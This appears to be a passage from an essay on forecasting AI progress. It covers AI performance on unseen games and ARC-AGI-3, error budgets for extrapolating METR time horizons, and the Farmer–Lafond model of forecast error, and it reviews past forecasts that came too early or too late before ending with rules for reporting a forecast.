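One argument for slow progress is that developers can't train AI on games the way they trained it on text. Language models learned from an enormous supply of existing writing. There are far fewer games, each with its own rules and controls, and a recording of someone else playing doesn't show what would have happened after a different move. The AI has to play for itself, and most commercial games run no faster than people play them. According to this argument, AI may master individual games but won't play enough different ones to learn how to approach a new game.

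According to Dorner's figures, the most practice the older methods used per Atari game grew between 2015 and 2020 from 200 million frames to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. This much practice was practical because old Atari games run extremely fast on modern computers. DeepMind's MuZero got through 20 billion frames in 12 hours. One copy of a game running at the normal speed of 60 frames a second would take more than ten years to produce that many frames, and 1,000 copies running at once would take about four days. The slowness of commercial games therefore makes training expensive but not impossible.

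The results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against the rest of the argument, at least for small turn-based games. Successful systems didn't need years of practice on each game. They formed theories, tested them and kept notes, skills a model can learn from text, mathematics and programming. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that was built on an open-source model and did no training on the test games. It tried short series of moves and saved the rules it had confirmed, the theories it had rejected and any useful programs. It ran offline on one graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

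The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal. Tufa Labs had also won the preview competition in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its preview system was a small network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture. By June 2026 the team had switched to a language model that played by writing code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's hand-designed tools made this model worse, and that most of its gains came from better models and from letting it see the game as an image. The trial-and-error approach did better than the leading language models in March 2026, but language models were far ahead of it by the end of the year.

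The argument could still be partly right, because developers may have trained their models on many games like these. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its older benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly named the colours that the benchmark assigns to each number, although nothing in the prompt mentioned them. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful. But developers can produce as much training material as they want for games of this type, because a language model can write thousands of small grid games and ARC Prize's software runs at more than 1,000 frames a second.

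They can't yet do the same for large commercial games, which take teams of people years to make. A shortage of games may therefore still limit progress on real-time play in detailed three-dimensional worlds, where a model needs fast visual judgment as well as reasoning. The 2026 successes with commercial games described here don't test this, because Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire both wait for the player at every important decision.

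### How near the game task is

AI had probably reached the target by September 2026 on a lenient reading that accepts turn-based games, a 50% success rate, and any scaffold that isn't specific to one game. GPT-6 Astra did much better than 50% on 55 games it had never seen, and needed fewer moves than people. The wins at Slay the Spire 2 and Pokémon FireRed suggest that the ability isn't limited to coloured grids, although neither game is completely unfamiliar.

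Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, well within the $1 million that Marcus and Brundage allow, so cost would not prevent an AI from meeting this reading. The run would exceed the earlier checklist's stricter limit of five times a game tester's pay. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much. Its price would have to halve 2.4 times to meet that limit.

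The milestone is much further away under the strict reading, which requires success at nearly all of 20 unreleased games, including fast action games, within the earlier checklist's limits on practice and help. As of 2026, nobody had published a result close to this. A forecaster can calculate part of the improvement needed, such as the 3.3 halvings from a 50% failure rate to 5%, but has no starting level for real-time games and no trend that includes them. METR's doubling time can't supply either, because it comes from work in which an agent can stop to think.

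Most people would include action games in "almost any new video game", so the outcome probably depends on how the judges treat real-time play. If they let the AI pause the game, success by the end of 2027 seems more likely than not, given how quickly the turn-based results improved. If the AI has to play at normal speed, failure seems somewhat more likely. A low score on the first good benchmark of real-time games would be weak evidence that success is far off, since a nearly perfect score came only four months after GPT-5.5's 0.43%.

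## Step five: put a range on the date and check the method's record

Every date calculated so far is a single point, and it could be wrong. The forecaster may have the wrong starting level or doubling time, the judges may interpret the target differently from the forecaster, or the trend may not continue.

### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error and how far it could move the date. The example here is a 10,000-line program, which would need 400 hours of human work at 25 finished lines an hour. That is ten times the 40-hour horizon used earlier for November 2026, so the horizon would have to double 3.3 times. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would succeed at half of such tasks 12 months later, in November 2027.

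| Source of error | Assumed range | Effect on the 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2.3 times too high or too low | about 4 months either way |
| Doubling time | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 5 months shorter to 4 months longer |
| Target | 100 to 1,600 hours of work | about 7 months either way |
| Trend break | the pace doubles or halves | 6 months shorter or 12 months longer |

Kinniment and colleagues published the range for the doubling time, which puts the wait between 7 and 16 months. The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. For a target 1,000 times the present level, the wait would be 36 months, with a range of 21 to 49 months from the doubling time alone. The starting level would still move the date by only about four months.

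The range for the target is an assumption: a factor of four, or two doublings, either way. That range is fairly modest, since the earlier conversions of 10,000 lines into hours ran from 200 to 4,000.

The wait could be anywhere from eight days to 32 months if the first three errors were all at their worst and in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, and each range has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. With errors of 4.3, 4.7 and 7.2 months, this gives 9.6 months either way, or a wait of roughly 2 to 22 months.

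Disagreement over the target contributes the most to this total. Agreeing exactly on the target would reduce the 9.6 months to 6.4, while measuring the doubling time perfectly would reduce it only to 8.4. The rule also slightly understates the total error here, because the errors aren't fully independent. If METR overestimates the newest model's horizon, the starting level is too high and the fitted doubling time is too short, and both make the date too early.

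A trend break needs separate treatment because it either happens or doesn't. The trend could break in either direction. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but if the argument about reinforcement learning is right, doublings will go back to taking about seven months. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the whole wait is half as long, a 20% chance that it is twice as long, and a 60% chance that the present pace continues. The median stays at about 12 months, but the 80% range becomes 4.5 to 24.5 months, or April 2027 to December 2028. The 95% range runs from January 2027 to October 2029. Without the possible break, the 80% range would have been about 6 to 18 months, so allowing for one mostly extends the late end.

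These weights are a judgment, but prediction markets can help check them. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months and a 5% chance to one over seven months. Their median was about 3.9 months, close to METR's later estimate of 3.6.

All of this assumes a 50% success rate. Requiring 90% adds 3.7 doublings on METR's curve, which moves the middle of the range to December 2028 and makes the error from the doubling time twice as large.

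### How errors grow with distance

The budget's first rows treat the pace of growth as constant but imperfectly known. In practice, the pace also varies from year to year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how much this variation matters and tested the result on past technologies.

They described the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of a good year is permanent in this model because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, whereas with a line fitted by least squares, the next point is expected to fall near the line again.

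A forecast τ years ahead then has two sources of error. Over τ years, τ shocks accumulate, and if each has variance K², their total has variance K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift as an average over m past years, and that average has variance K²/m. Using it for τ years multiplies the error by τ, and therefore its variance by τ². Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

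The table gives the typical error, the square root of this variance, in units of K.

| Years ahead | 5 past years | 20 past years | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

More history helps with distant forecasts, but accumulated shocks would still cause errors even if the drift were known perfectly. With little history, K is also uncertain, which raises the expected squared error by a further factor of (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), or two when m is five.

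Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They went back to each past date, made forecasts from only the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted, because the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. When Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, chosen to match the errors, the formula fitted well for nearly every forecast length.

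This is good evidence that exponential trends often continue for many years, and the test data included several trends that changed direction or speed. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster looking at a young technology can't know which group it will end up in.

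The formula's ranges are also wide. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years of data, yet the formula gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The same calculation works for the six METR horizons in the earlier line-fitting example, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. In this model the drift depends only on the first and last points, so the doubling time is 5.0 months instead of the 4.5 from least squares. Adjusted for the uneven gaps between releases, K is about 1.3 doublings for a year. The forecast error one year ahead has a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, or nearly six months at the recent pace. A 95% range would be at least 11 months either way, more than twice what the published interval for the doubling time implies.

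Six models are too few to estimate K reliably, but Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough check. In their sample, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. For growth of tenfold a year, one curve gives a K of 1.3 doublings and the other gives 2.6. No technology in their sample improved nearly that fast, so this check extrapolates far beyond the data.

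A few dozen AI models are a weaker basis for a forecast than those 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond could learn how large errors usually are because beer, transistors and solar panels had mostly separate histories. The models METR tests, by contrast, come from a handful of companies that use similar chips and training methods, and they attempt the same tasks. If the errors in 30 models' results had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only about as informative as the average of two independent results.

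The two cases also differ in how much history is useful. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past years, up to 16, the most they reported. With METR's data, including the years before 2023 gives a doubling time that has recently been too long. This suggests the pace of AI progress is less stable than that of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied.

### Forecasts that came too late

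In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which looked too low within two months. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40, a 60% range 1.4 doublings wide. Measurement error alone gave the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, a 60% range of 1.6 doublings, so her range left no room for error in the assumed pace of doubling.

By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks in December. She relied on both METR's noisy estimate of 12 hours and the results on the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those tasks at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

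She may have overcorrected. The rough figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 0.7 doublings above her January median but at least 1.3 below her March guess. But that figure comes from a different suite, and newer models may already exceed it.

In a broader review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found the same kind of mistake in almost every group. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) predicted the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

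| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

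Todd's own forecasts on the first two were higher than most. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This equivalence holds for low scores but not for scores near the top.

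The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

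These results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in this period, but the dozens of errors are not independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks together, so anyone who missed that development was wrong about all three. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

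### Forecasts that came too early

*2025 in AI predictions*, by contrast, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. One person had expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%, one doubling short. Others had predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs or reach AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the review found false in the relevant sense.

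The two reviews looked at different people. The reviewer warned that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd drew partly on a survey and a forecasting panel, which also include people who expect little to happen. Todd's sources therefore give a more accurate picture of forecasters in general, while the other review is a better guide to the predictions that attract attention.

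A forecast can also miss its deadline and still be close. The OpenAI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution nine months after his deadline, about 28 years before the median date in the researchers' survey.

Elon Musk's forecasts have a more basic flaw. They repeat Moravec's mistake of assuming a link between computing power and intelligence. In April 2024 Musk said that AI hardware was growing tenfold every nine months or faster, and from this he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that in August 2026 Musk made a similar prediction for the end of 2027, having "quietly" moved the date by two years.

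Marcus's own forecast for 2025 did better. He predicted that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. The reviewer judged the prediction correct, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. The prediction was cautious, since a system could have solved four tasks without proving it wrong, and it was judged by one reviewer rather than by the bet's judges.

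In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That is hard to reconcile with the proof task, since Claude had already translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. He can fairly reply that the bet's footnote proposes 20 varied papers, and this was one famous theorem. His count is easier to defend for the tasks that demand reliability, such as bug-free code.

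### What the crowds expected

Crowd forecasts initially favored Marcus on the bet and the optimists on code. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Brundage had staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but a fair stake at that probability would have been about $410. Marcus and Brundage later added a note explaining that the bet's odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence.

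That confidence was probably excessive. If the ten tasks were independent, a 91% chance of success on at least eight would require about an 89% chance on each. Only exceptional people could do some of them. The tasks aren't fully independent, since one better model could solve several at once, but Brundage still needs at least eight successes.

The same Metaculus page listed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030, and a 90% chance for proof translation. The forecasters therefore expected AI to do much of what Marcus doubted, but not to complete eight of his ten harder tasks within three years.

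In July 2025, traders on Manifold gave an 80% chance that AI would succeed at the 10,000-line program by the end of 2029. Their question used the softer standard of no more bugs than a human's version. Agents have since written much longer programs, so a forecaster who started from 80% should now give a higher estimate. The evidence also favours Brundage more than it did in January 2025, mainly because of progress on proofs and unfamiliar games. But neither of these old figures is a current probability, and a forecaster who quotes one should give its date.

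### Following the trend or doubting it

Marcus and Naam criticise extrapolation for different reasons. Marcus points to the gap between impressive results and dependable ability. He argues that machines still make things up and fail at much that smart people can do, and that journalists report executives' dates without checking how earlier ones turned out. Naam accepts that AI is improving quickly but objects that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can grade. He also compared the horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with those in the original *AI 2027* scenario, and found that the scenario's were more than 110 times as long, a gap of 6.8 doublings, or about two years at the recent pace.

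Defenders point to the record. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts even though many readers considered it extreme. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Naam says the forecasters he criticises have often been "stunningly accurate". Both sides can be right, because revenue and benchmark scores can match a forecast while agents still struggle with messy work.

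Extrapolation also did well at predicting AI's progress in forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. He believed the founders who told him that their systems were making large profits on prediction markets. But in a controlled comparison, reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so AI has roughly caught up with the professionals without clearly passing them.

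METR's January 2026 estimates let us directly test whether it was better to trust the trend or doubt it. Each row starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon in November 2025 and continues one of the trends a forecaster could have chosen in January.

| Assumption | Forecast for 20 November 2026 | Error against 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 5.3 hours | 2.9 doublings too low |
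| Trend since 2019, 6.5 months | 19 hours | 1.1 doublings too low |
| Trend since 2023, 4.3 months | 36 hours | 0.1 doublings too low |
| Trend since 2024, 2.9 months | 92 hours | 1.2 doublings too high |

The forecast that assumed progress would stop was by far the worst. Assuming a return to the long-run pace was about as wrong as extending the steepest recent trend. The third row's forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because the 40-hour figure could easily be off by a factor of two and nobody knew in January which starting year to use.

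Other forecasts built on the slower trend look late as well. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which put a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. Two weeks is 80 hours of work, one doubling from 40, so the present count gives March 2027. METR extended its six-year trend and projected that agents would complete month-long projects by the end of the decade. A month is 167 hours of work, now 2.1 doublings away, so the present count gives July 2027.

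So since 2024, people who followed the trend have predicted measured quantities better than people who doubted it. Skeptics have done better on claims about AGI or the end of office work, which rarely had a measured starting level or a clear target. But we can't tell from eighteen months of faster growth when a trend will break, and forecasters have changed their minds quickly in both directions. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the *AI 2027* team's rough median for superhuman coding was 2028 in April 2025. Lifland's later medians that year were May 2031 for an automated coder and March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher, which would let a company do without human researchers. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the superhuman researcher to 2027. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Any of these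 revisions would have moved the date outside a range of a few months.

### Rules for reporting the forecast

1. Define the target with its success rate, conditions and judge. If people disagree about its meaning, give a separate date for each reading, because an average of the two may fit neither.
2. State the starting level, the date of the measurement, the doubling time and the years of data behind it, so that readers can redo the sum.
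3. Give a median and a range with a stated probability. "Between 2027 and 2029" could mean a 50% or a 95% range, and nobody can score it without knowing which.
4. State the probability of a trend break in each direction, and say that it is a judgment. If the target might never be reached, give that a probability too.
5. Name the largest error in the budget and what would reduce it.
6. Choose a checkpoint before the deadline. From 40 hours in November 2026, doublings of 3.6 months lead to about 127 hours after six months. Half that pace leads to 71 hours and twice that pace to about 400.
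7. Keep the old forecast when publishing a new one, and score the forecasts that came too late as well as those that came too early.

For the 400-hour program, the result might read:

On 20 November 2026, the best estimate of the leading 50% time horizon was 40 hours, which could be off by a factor of 2.3. Agents will probably succeed at half of well-specified, automatically checked 400-hour software tasks by November 2027. The 80% range is April 2027 to December 2028, and there is about a 60% chance that agents reach this level by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and a 40% chance that the pace doubles or halves. The largest source of error is the estimate of how many hours of work the program represents. The forecast does not cover programs that must have no bugs.
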